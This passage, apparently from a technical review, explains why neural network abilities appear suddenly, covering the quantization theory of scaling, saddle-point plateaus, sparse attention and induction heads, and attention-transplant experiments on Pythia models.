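Training networks of several sizes on the same artificial language until each stops improving could distinguish these cases. If percolation in the data is the whole explanation, all of them should show the transition at nearly the same number of pairs. If chain length is the bottleneck, shallow networks should need more pairs to reach the transition and should fail first on long chains. If a network still failed after far more data than larger networks needed, the cause would have to be something other than missing links. In the settings they report, Lubana and colleagues vary the number of properties, entities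 and classes but not the size of the network.

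## Discrete skills hidden under a smooth loss curve

In Lubana and colleagues' artificial language, one transition was large enough to make the loss drop suddenly on every task. The overall loss of a large language model rarely drops this way, even when the model gains particular abilities abruptly. One explanation is that the model learns a huge number of skills, each suddenly, but each skill matters for such a small share of the text that learning it barely changes the overall loss.

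### Quanta and the power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of the loss curve. They call the skills quanta, by analogy with Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum could be a single fact or a general procedure such as continuing a numbered list. The theory makes three assumptions:

- A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned.
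- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which text requires the quanta follow a power law.

Let p_k be the share of tokens that require the k-th most frequent quantum. The third assumption makes p_k proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token requires at most one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of a + (b − a)S, where S is the share of tokens that require a quantum beyond the n-th. S is the sum of p_k over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss above its floor of a follows a power law in the number of quanta learned.

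In a small example with α = 1, p_k is 0.61/k². The loss on a text is 1 if the model lacks the skill the text requires and 0 otherwise. The model learns a skill once it has been trained on 100 texts that require it.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Loss on texts that require skill 20 | Loss on texts that require skill 50 | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.240 |
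| 10,000 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.081 |
| 100,000 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

Each tenfold increase in data divides the average loss by about three, although every skill is all-or-nothing. The model learns skill 20 at about 66,000 examples. The loss on texts that require it falls from 1 to 0, but the average loss falls only from 0.0312 to 0.0296, or 5%. In general, learning skill k removes about α/k of the remaining loss above the floor. For the thousandth skill in this example, that is 0.1%, which is too small to notice on a loss curve.

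Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to the parameter count N and the loss falls as N^−α. If every quantum requires the same number of examples, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, because each new quantum is rarer than the last. The loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, the loss falls with the same exponent in training steps as in data.

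The Chinchilla formula provides a rough check of the theory. Its fitted exponent for parameters is 0.34, so the theory predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, close to the fitted value of 0.28. Exponents from other studies vary too much to confirm or rule out the prediction. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why a larger model gains less when unique data is scarce. On this account, repeating the same text supplies no new rare skills.

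### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task built to satisfy its assumptions. The parity of a set of bits is whether their sum is odd or even. In a sparse parity problem, a network receives a long string of bits and must output the parity of a few of them, without being told which. Their multitask version has 500 such problems, each using a different set of three bits out of 100. Extra control bits indicate which problem to solve. The frequencies of the problems follow a power law with α = 0.4.

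In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent problems, while the average loss followed a power law in parameters, data and training steps.

Not all the exponents matched the theory, which predicts 0.29 for training steps, while the measured value was about 0.45. One reason is that the network learned rare problems faster than expected, in time proportional to p_k^−0.81 instead of p_k^−1, but correcting for this would raise the prediction only to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may come from having only 500 problems, because the average loss reaches zero once the network has learned them all. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn the n-th skill grows only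 in proportion to n under some common optimizers.

### An exact curve for each skill

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly but has no equation for how they are learned. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, provide one for the parity task. Their model has a built-in function for each skill, which gives the right parity on its own problem and zero on all the others. Training only has to adjust how strongly the model uses each function, and this strength is the product of two adjustable numbers. Since no input involves two skills, each skill develops as if the others did not exist. With enough data, its strength after T steps, as a fraction of full strength, is

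R_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/R_0 − 1) · e^(−c·p_k·T)),

where R_0 is the initial strength and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve, because growth in either of the two numbers speeds up growth in the other. T appears only in the product p_k·T, so a skill that is half as frequent follows the same curve at half the speed.

A real network has no built-in skill functions and must learn them. To account for this, Nam and colleagues added one constant for each control variable and fitted these constants to a network learning a single skill. They then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills, with α = 0.6. The table gives the model's requirements for the most and least frequent of the five.

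| Control variable | Requirement for each skill | First skill | Fifth skill | Exponent of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | Time proportional to 1/p_k | 1 unit of time | 13 units | α/(α+1) |
| Training examples | About 800 examples of the skill | 1,350 in total | 17,700 in total | α/(α+1) |
| Hidden neurons | About 4 neurons | 4 | 20 | α |

The predictions matched the onset of the skills fairly well, though the network took longer than predicted to fully learn each skill. When the number of hidden neurons was the variable, results differed widely between runs, and some networks with few neurons learned a rarer skill first. In a separate test on a Transformer, the time a skill took to reach 5% strength grew with the skill's rank as the formula predicts.

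The mismatch that appears when the amount of data is varied matters most for precursors. According to the model, a network with a tenth of the required examples should already have 5% of the skill, and one with half of them should have 29%. Real networks acquired the skill more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suggest that a network may treat a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the more frequent skills.

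### What single tokens show

Nobody knows in advance which skills ordinary text requires, so Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for the Pythia family of open language models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that requires a single quantum, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

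Michaud and colleagues call these tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that each benefits from several quanta. This explanation makes the theory much harder to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

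An earlier comparison, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), found that models learned tasks gradually during training even when the scores jumped between model sizes. This is weaker evidence against discrete skills than it seems, because learning that follows Nam and colleagues' formula can also look gradual on a linear time axis. If a skill starts at 0.1% strength, the climb from 10% to 90% takes nearly half of the total time to reach 90%.

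Michaud and colleagues also searched for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient for each, which describes how changing each parameter would affect the loss on that token. Tokens with similar gradients probably depend on the same mechanism, so the researchers grouped them by this similarity. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences, although most involved predicting the same token each time.

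If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should also follow a power law. The measured exponent was −1.24, compared with −1.08 predicted from Pythia's loss curve. Michaud and colleagues consider this a match because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But the same method gave about −1.1 on the parity task, where the true value was −1.4. The prediction also depends on how the loss curve is fitted. Fitting a power law to Pythia's mean loss gives −1.08, but the Chinchilla formula, which subtracts a floor, would imply −1.34. The measurement is too imprecise to distinguish between these predictions.

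The power law in the loss is not strong evidence for quanta either, because other theories also predict it. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the power law from the way vocabulary and entropy grow with the length of a text. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses a percolation model of data to derive subtasks with power-law frequencies, which supports the third assumption. But the model suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel, which conflicts with the first two assumptions.

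### Splitting the loss by direction

If predicting a token depends on several skills, the token's loss curve can be smooth even though the model learns each skill suddenly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate the skills by splitting each token's loss by the direction in which the parameters moved.

They first choose a set of directions in parameter space. At regular intervals in training, they add the direction along which the loss curves most sharply, keeping it at right angles to those already chosen. Then, for each token and each direction, they calculate how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction. For example, if the parameters move by 0.1 in a direction where the token's loss has a slope of −2, that movement lowers the loss by about 0.2. A further term corrects for curvature. Adding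 up these contributions over training gives a curve for each token in each direction, and an algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves.

One test of the method used a small Transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit place but didn't isolate the skill of carrying a one. In the purest group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, close to the rate expected by chance in the tens and hundreds places. Splitting the loss by direction before grouping raised that share to 97%.

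Kangaslahti and colleagues also looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off, and found them in 36% of the groups from the split loss and none from the ordinary curves.

With so many directions and groups, some patterns could appear by chance. The method has several safeguards against this. It discards directions along which the average loss rises, since these mostly reflect oscillation, and it drops tokens whose loss rises along a given direction, as well as tokens that fit no group. Kangaslahti and colleagues also compared their directions with two alternatives:

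| Directions used | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharpest curvature | 97% | 36% |
| Sharpest curvature, checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |
| Random | 90% | 3% |

The carry result is unlikely to be due to chance, because each group had to contain at least 150 tokens, and random sampling would almost never produce a group that size with 97% carries. But random directions also reached 90%, so no single direction seems to be the carrying skill.

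The evidence for breakthroughs is weaker. The method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changes fastest, but even a gentle curve has such a point. The 36% therefore shows that many changes came late, not that they were abrupt. The low figure for random directions suggests that noise alone doesn't usually produce late changes. But Kangaslahti and colleagues report no formal false-discovery rate, and they chose the directions and tuned the grouping on the same addition task they used to evaluate them.

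They then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one group that one or two parts of speech could describe. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the preceding noun. Its curve mirrored that of a group of similar phrases that don't rename the preceding noun, such as items in a list. There are no known skills to check these groups against, and no figure for how often random groups of tokens would fit such a simple description.

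Even if the breakthroughs are real, they occur in a component of the loss. The ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed fairly smooth, so an evaluator testing the ability would have seen gradual improvement.

### Skills that build on one another

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) drop the assumption that frequency alone decides the order of learning. In their theory, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that require it and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. For example, x⁸ may be hard for a network to learn directly but much easier once it has learned to square a number.

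The results on 64 independent parity problems resembled those of Michaud and colleagues. The loss on each problem dropped sharply, but the average loss fell over a span 23 times as wide as the typical single drop. The model generally learned more frequent problems first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeats with new seeds or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77, so frequency left much of the timing unexplained even among problems of similar difficulty.

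Other problems combined two parities, one specific to the problem and one shared with other problems. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one of the two can determine the answer half the time and is at chance the other half, which gives an average loss of exactly half a bit. In the example shown, the loss paused near half a bit from about step 750 and fell to zero much later. The quanta theory predicts this pattern for a polygenic token, with a plateau for each missing skill. However, the network first solved the problem perfectly at step 11,400, before the shared parity passed its own test at step 12,550, so it may not have been using the two parts as the theory describes.

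The order of learning also depended on how often each problem appeared in the training data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple problems and on harder ones built from them. When the two kinds were nearly equally frequent, the networks always learned the simple problem first. When the harder problems were five times as frequent, the networks learned 73 of 96 before the simpler ones they were built on. An ability can therefore appear before its apparent prerequisite if the training data contains enough direct examples of it.

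Finally, they recovered 13 candidate quanta from a small Transformer that had learned to write numbers in English words. A simplified model built from these units predicted the same next word as the original 85% of the time, but wrote 46% of numbers entirely correctly, compared with 70% for the original. Units that appeared later tended to be rarer and more complex, although the recovery method did not require this.

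When each unit had to be either on or off for a given prediction, the units explained 45% to 53% of the variation in how training steps helped individual predictions. Without that restriction, the same number of components explained 75% to 79%. About a fifth of the total effect was negative, meaning that training steps made some predictions worse, and the units cannot represent this. Even in this simple task, the quanta are a useful approximation that leaves out much of what happened. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tried the method on natural language.

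### Can anyone list the quanta?

Liu and colleagues object that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the results often don't correspond to skills people can interpret. The newer methods from Kangaslahti and colleagues and from Minniti and colleagues have the same limitation, because they need checkpoints from the training run in which the skills appeared. Simple descriptions fitted only six of the 13 units for number names well, and no single component handled zeros inside a number. These methods can help explain a finished model but can't predict which skills a future model will acquire.

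Liu and colleagues also object that the original theory treats skills as independent, whereas composite tasks in their study mostly appeared no earlier than their parts. Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. Minniti and colleagues add one, which makes the theory more plausible but harder to use. Frequencies can be estimated from text, but κ depends on what the network has already learned and has no direct measure.

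### Frequent skills, rare skills and the training text

If the quanta theory is right, a small model should already have the frequent skills in nearly complete form. A rare skill that doesn't depend on others may leave almost no trace. By Nam and colleagues' formula, a skill that starts at 0.1% strength reaches only 0.2% after a tenth of the time it needs to reach half strength, and 3% after half that time. Increasing model size instead of training time gives even less warning, because in the formula a skill has no strength until the network has enough neurons for every more frequent skill.

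A skill that depends on others should be easier to anticipate. Before the skill appears, the model may already have the prerequisites, and its loss on the new task may have paused at an intermediate level. A benchmark that draws on quanta of very different frequencies should improve gradually, so its early scores give some indication of later ones. If its quanta are about equally rare, the scores should stay low and then rise together.

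The best evidence for forecasting a rare independent skill is in the training text. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help to predict that text. A developer could record when a model learned several known skills, plot those times against the skills' frequencies and extend the line to the frequency of the missing skill. The forecast depends heavily on the line's slope. A skill 100 times rarer than a known one should take 100 times as long to learn if learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, but about 42 times as long if it is inversely proportional to frequency raised to the power 0.81, the exponent measured on the parity task. The method also assumes that the missing skill is no harder to learn than the known ones, which the developer can't check before the model has learned it.

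## Why training stalls and then improves suddenly

During training, the loss on a single task often barely changes for a stretch, called a plateau, and then falls rapidly. Even a network with two adjustable weights behaves this way.

### A product of two small weights

Suppose a network has to learn a number s, the strength of some relation between inputs and correct outputs, and represents it as the product of two weights, a and b. The loss is (s − ab)²/2. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight downhill at a speed proportional to the slope of the loss:

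da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. If both start close to zero, neither can change quickly, even when the error is large. A network that stored s in a single weight w would follow dw/dt = s − w, so it would learn fastest at the beginning and have no plateau.

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

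du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s. As it gets close to s, the factor s − u brings the growth to a halt. The result is the S-shaped curve of Nam and colleagues' model. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equation for the time that u takes to grow from u₀ to u₁:

t = (1/2s) · ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

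With s = 1, a product that starts at 0.01 reaches half its final value at t = 2.3. One that starts at 0.0001 gets there at t = 4.6, and one that starts at 0.000001 at t = 6.9, so the wait grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 each time, so a smaller starting value makes the rise look more sudden only relative to the longer wait. With training time as the control variable, the rise is a crossover.

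Most of the progress is barely visible in the loss. In the slowest of these examples, u has grown a thousandfold halfway through the wait, from 0.000001 to 0.001, while the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. On a logarithmic scale, u rises in a straight line throughout the plateau.

### Deeper products and saddle points

At a = b = 0, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so if a network started exactly there, its weights would never change. This point is a saddle rather than a minimum, because the loss falls if the two weights grow together and rises if they take opposite signs. Small initial weights put the network near the saddle, and the plateau is the time it takes to move away.

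Deeper networks multiply more weights together. If r equal weights must have the product s, each weight w follows dw/dt = w^(r−1)(s − w^r). The table gives the time each weight takes to grow to 0.1 when s = 1.

| Weights in the product | Starting at 0.01 | Starting at 0.001 | Starting at 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | about 500,000 | about 50 million |

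Growth is proportional to the current size with two weights and to the square of the size with three. With three weights, starting ten times smaller therefore makes initial growth a hundred times slower and the wait about ten times as long.

These formulas describe networks without the nonlinear functions that real ones apply between layers. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved that the same three regimes hold for fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities. If r layers start at a small size ε, the escape time doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. Because r counts only the layers that start small, a very deep network can still escape quickly. The escape time is inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the target. In simulations with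 one to six small layers, they fitted one constant for each r at a single value of ε, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at other values.

A target usually contains several relations of different strengths. In the two-weight model, a relation that starts at 0.000001 reaches half strength at time 6.9 if s = 1 and at time 13.1 if s = 0.5. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a plateau between them, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the network's weights first turn towards the right directions, while their effect is still negligible, and the strengths grow later, one after another.

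*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this account to convolutional and attention-based networks, which first learn solutions that need few hidden units. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies deep networks with ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero. It finds that the best escape route from the first saddle is also simple, because one direction in the weights dominates the others in the deeper layers.

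The steps in the loss don't always correspond to separate features. Rawal and DeWeese showed that a network with a single output can learn several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle.

In the simplest cases, making a network wider doesn't shorten the plateau much. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. During the plateau, each unit's small chance resemblance to the target grows exponentially, independently of the other units. Adding units shortens the plateau only by a constant factor, mainly because one of them is more likely to start out well aligned with the target.

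It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that the pure saddle-to-saddle picture best fits early training and simple settings, and that noise and interactions among many dimensions complicate it in larger networks. Barez and colleagues also note that researchers have not fully linked these dynamics to how attention heads specialise in realistic Transformers. Noise from training on random batches does not seem to be the main obstacle, since Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that it leaves the basic pattern intact.

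### Hidden progress on parity, and the difference from grokking

Rawal and DeWeese's theory requires some direct correlation between inputs and target. Parity problems have none, because knowing any single bit doesn't help predict the answer. A learner that has to find three relevant bits among 50 has 19,600 possible sets to choose from, and a guess with two of the three bits right does no better than a random one.

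In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on such problems, with up to 30 bits in the main tests. Most plateaued for a long time and then improved sharply. Several observations contradict the explanation that the networks were searching at random until they found the solution by luck. No network succeeded very early in a million runs, whereas a random search is as likely to succeed at the start as at any later moment. Runs with the same initial weights but different data took similar times. Widening the networks stopped speeding up learning beyond a certain width, although a wider network would amount to more random searches in parallel.

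Barak and colleagues instead found a weak signal that is present from the start. When averaged over enough examples, the first gradient differs slightly in size between the relevant bits and the others, and training steadily amplifies the difference. To track this, they measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose throughout the plateau. They proved that in an idealised network, the error stays above 49% for nearly all of the time before the network succeeds. Each relevant weight in that network grows at a speed set by the product of the other relevant weights, which is the same feedback as in the two-weight model. Some wide networks with polynomial nonlinearities had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the beginning.

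In all these runs, the network received new examples at every step, so it could not memorise them, and its training and test losses stayed close. In grokking, by contrast, the training loss is already low when test accuracy rises. Barak and colleagues produced grokking on the same parity problems by giving the network a small, fixed set of examples. A language model that sees most of its text only once is closer to the fresh-data case, so a jump in its abilities during training need not involve a delay between memorising and generalising.

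### Why sparse attention is slow to form

An attention head gives a weight to each position it can see in a text, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the information there. Many tasks need a sparse pattern, with nearly all the weight on one or a few positions. But at the start of training, the weights are almost equal. If only one token in a text of 512 matters, it gets about 0.2% of the weight, so the average mostly reflects the other 511.

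Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, turned this into a solvable model. The input is T random vectors, each with d components, and the correct output depends only on the last one. The network has to learn both where to look and what to do with the information it finds there. Let g be the lead in attention score that the right token has over the others. Its share of attention is then

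1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−g)).

Let v measure how far the output weights have moved towards the correct ones. Both g and v start at zero, and near the start they follow

dv/dt = (1 + g)/(T√d) and dg/dt = v/(T√d).

At first only v can grow, because attending to the right token doesn't help until the network can use that token's content. It grows slowly because the useful signal is only 1/T of the average, where T is the context length. Once v is above zero, attention begins to shift toward the right token. This strengthens the signal for v, and as v grows, attention shifts faster. The length of the plateau is proportional to T√d times a slowly growing logarithm. With d = 64, Zucchet and colleagues' formula gives a plateau about 2.2 times as long when the context doubles from 512 to 1,024 tokens.

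In a standard two-layer Transformer, the plateau also lengthened as T and d increased, but the exponents were different (0.80 for T and 1.29 for d) and varied with the optimizer and the details of the task. The model therefore explains why longer contexts delay the jump, but it can't predict when the jump will happen in a real network.

Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears B times in the context, it starts with B times as much attention, and the theoretical plateau is B times shorter. Repeating one particular token across many training examples also shortens the plateau, because the network learns early to use that token, and this draws attention to the right position.

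When a task requires learning several patterns, performance can improve in several jumps. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained small Transformers on sequences where the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. By training step 60, all three attention heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

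In a simplified version of the network, smaller initial attention weights slowed this process. When these weights started at zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only the first pattern. With less training data, the networks went through fewer stages, so the data can determine which patterns a model ever learns.

### Induction heads

The best-known sparse pattern in language models is that of the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head predicts B. This requires attention in two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds information to each token's representation about which token came before it. A head in the later layer uses that information to attend to the token that followed A, which is B, and copies it.

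*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form during a short window early in training, when language models quickly get better at using earlier context. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings, and the change developed in the same way on a different dataset. After the change, the models are worse at predicting what follows a repeated token when it differs from what followed that token before, because they now expect the earlier sequence to repeat.

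In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small Transformer trained on a related labelling task improved to 99.99% accuracy just as its second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label. The first-layer heads had contributed directly to the predictions earlier in training, but removing their direct contribution later lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points.

Two theories disagree about whether the parts of an induction head give advance warning that the whole will form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced the mechanism to three numbers, one for each layer's attention and one for the output. They proved that the three emerge in a fixed order and that the total time this takes is proportional to the square of the context length. Because the order is fixed, an early part could serve as a precursor.

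But Zucchet and colleagues found that both attention patterns formed at the same time when a Transformer learned to recall which value had followed a given key. The time it needed to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of key-value pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. The exponent is close to Muşat and colleagues' square law, but the order of events differs. Muşat and colleagues' proof applies to a simplified network that starts from zero, so the evidence from the fuller Transformer is probably a better guide to what happens in practice.

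In the same recall task, repetition in the context made the ability appear up to four times sooner. But too much repetition taught the network a shortcut, such as choosing the most frequent value, which failed on tests without repetition.

### What changes during the plateau

If attention is the slow part to learn, it should start changing before the loss drops. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) tested this with a small Transformer that reads 16 numbers and has to output the first one, then the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The share of attention on the right positions rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

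During this time, the network quickly learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number. In most other positions, it repeated itself. After about 50 steps, about 80% of output tokens were the same as the token after them. The internal vectors for different positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means two vectors point the same way). Both measures then declined as attention improved.

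Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was the cause by changing it during training. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten from the start made the network learn faster and its internal vectors much less alike. Reducing that attention prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) from a trained one, it learned the rest without a significant plateau. Supplying the trained feed-forward layers, or the embeddings and output layer, did not have this effect.

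These interventions are strong evidence for small networks on simple tasks, but the evidence from language models is narrower. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the internal vectors also became nearly parallel within a few steps of training. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, their similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Repetition and parallel vectors occur in real pretraining, but they disappear so early that they are of little use for predicting an ability that emerges much later.

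### Transplanting attention in Pythia

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same bottleneck in pretrained language models. The study used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Each run had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

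They tested four abilities, each mainly with a single prompt. The model had to copy a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient of an action. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average and failed less often. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded on the copying task, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size acquired an ability at very different points in training.

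In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues show in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the full training run. Probability is a continuous metric, so a pass/fail threshold cannot have created this jump. But plotting probability can still make an improvement look more sudden than it is. A language model computes probabilities from scores by an exponential formula, so a steady rise in the correct token's score would also produce an S-shaped curve. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would be invisible on a plot with a linear scale.

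In their central experiment, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint that lacked the ability and the first that had it. They replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the pattern from the later one, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose. After doing this for every head, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads at once.

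The transplant recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both. Transplanting fewer heads had a weaker effect. So the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information, but its attention heads weren't retrieving it.

This is the best causal evidence so far that attention limits an ability in a pretrained language model. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads because they raised the probability on the same prompt, which favours a positive result. The earlier checkpoint was also usually no more than 1,000 steps before the jump, so the experiment doesn't show how long the rest of the mechanism had been ready.

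The models also learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for different copying prompts overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, but far from completely. A benchmark score averaged over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

### Context length and sparsity

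Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues used two artificial tasks for which it is known. In the first task, a Transformer reads a row of random bits and has to produce a second row, where each bit is the parity of a few bits in the first row. With 16 bits per row and three relevant bits for each output bit, the loss fell in abrupt steps. In the step they examined, the network learned one output bit at the same time as two heads concentrated their attention on the right positions.

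The difficulty depended on both the length of the row and the number of relevant bits. With eight bits per row, the network could learn any pattern. With 16, it did worst when about half the bits were relevant, and with 32, it learned almost nothing except patterns in which one bit or all of them mattered. Sparser patterns are therefore not always harder. The number of possible sets is greatest when half the bits are relevant, with 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16 but only 560 ways to choose 3.

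The task also mixes two sources of difficulty, so the effect of sparsity may be partly due to parity. When only one bit is relevant, the answer is a copy of that bit and correlates with it. When two or more are relevant, no single bit correlates with the answer, as in Barak and colleagues' problems.

The second task separates the two better. The colour of each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before, according to one of 256 rules that the network has to infer from earlier rows. The attention pattern stays simple, but longer rows make the relevant cells harder to find. As rows grew from 4 to 256 cells, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Changing the number of rules or colours usually had little effect on the length of the plateau. Each batch had a fixed number of tokens, so longer rows also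 meant fewer examples per batch, which may explain some of the delay.

In both tasks, adding a bias towards the right positions almost removed the plateau. With the bias, the coloured-cell network started to improve after about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. The parity network learned a pattern with 8 relevant bits out of 16 in under 1,000 steps, whereas without the bias it made almost no progress in 10,000.

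More attention heads also helped in both tasks, which could explain why larger language models acquire abilities sooner. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. Adding layers had a less consistent effect. It helped with the coloured cells when there were many rules, but using 8 or 12 layers prevented the network from learning the parity task.

The Pythia results cover only elementary abilities and models with fewer than a billion parameters. In the artificial tasks, the right pattern depends on position, whereas an induction head has to find a token by its content. Baherwani and colleagues say that content-based patterns may behave differently, and that it is still unknown whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

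### Finding the missing pattern in a small model

The main precursor in this account is partial attention structure. Before the ability appears, some heads should already give the relevant positions more attention than chance would predict, and their share of attention should grow while the task loss stays flat. To measure this, a tester needs access to the model's internals and has to know which positions matter, which is easy for copying but hard for most reasoning tasks.

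Testing a model on shorter prompts might reveal an emerging ability early, without access to the model's internals. If a head gives the right token a lead of g = 4 over every other token, the attention formula gives that token about 10% of the attention in a context of 512 tokens, but 74% in a context of 20. A model that fails on long prompts might therefore succeed on short ones, or when the relevant token appears several times. Nobody has yet tested how far in advance this would reveal an ability, and a short prompt may also make the task easier in other ways.

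Repeated measurements could roughly predict when an ability will appear. If a mechanism's hidden strength grows tenfold between steps 1,000 and 2,000, from 0.0001 to 0.001, it should reach 0.1 around step 4,000. This assumes exponential growth, as in the two-weight model. If the mechanism multiplies three or more small parts, its strength grows faster than exponentially, and the ability will appear sooner than a straight line on a logarithmic plot suggests.

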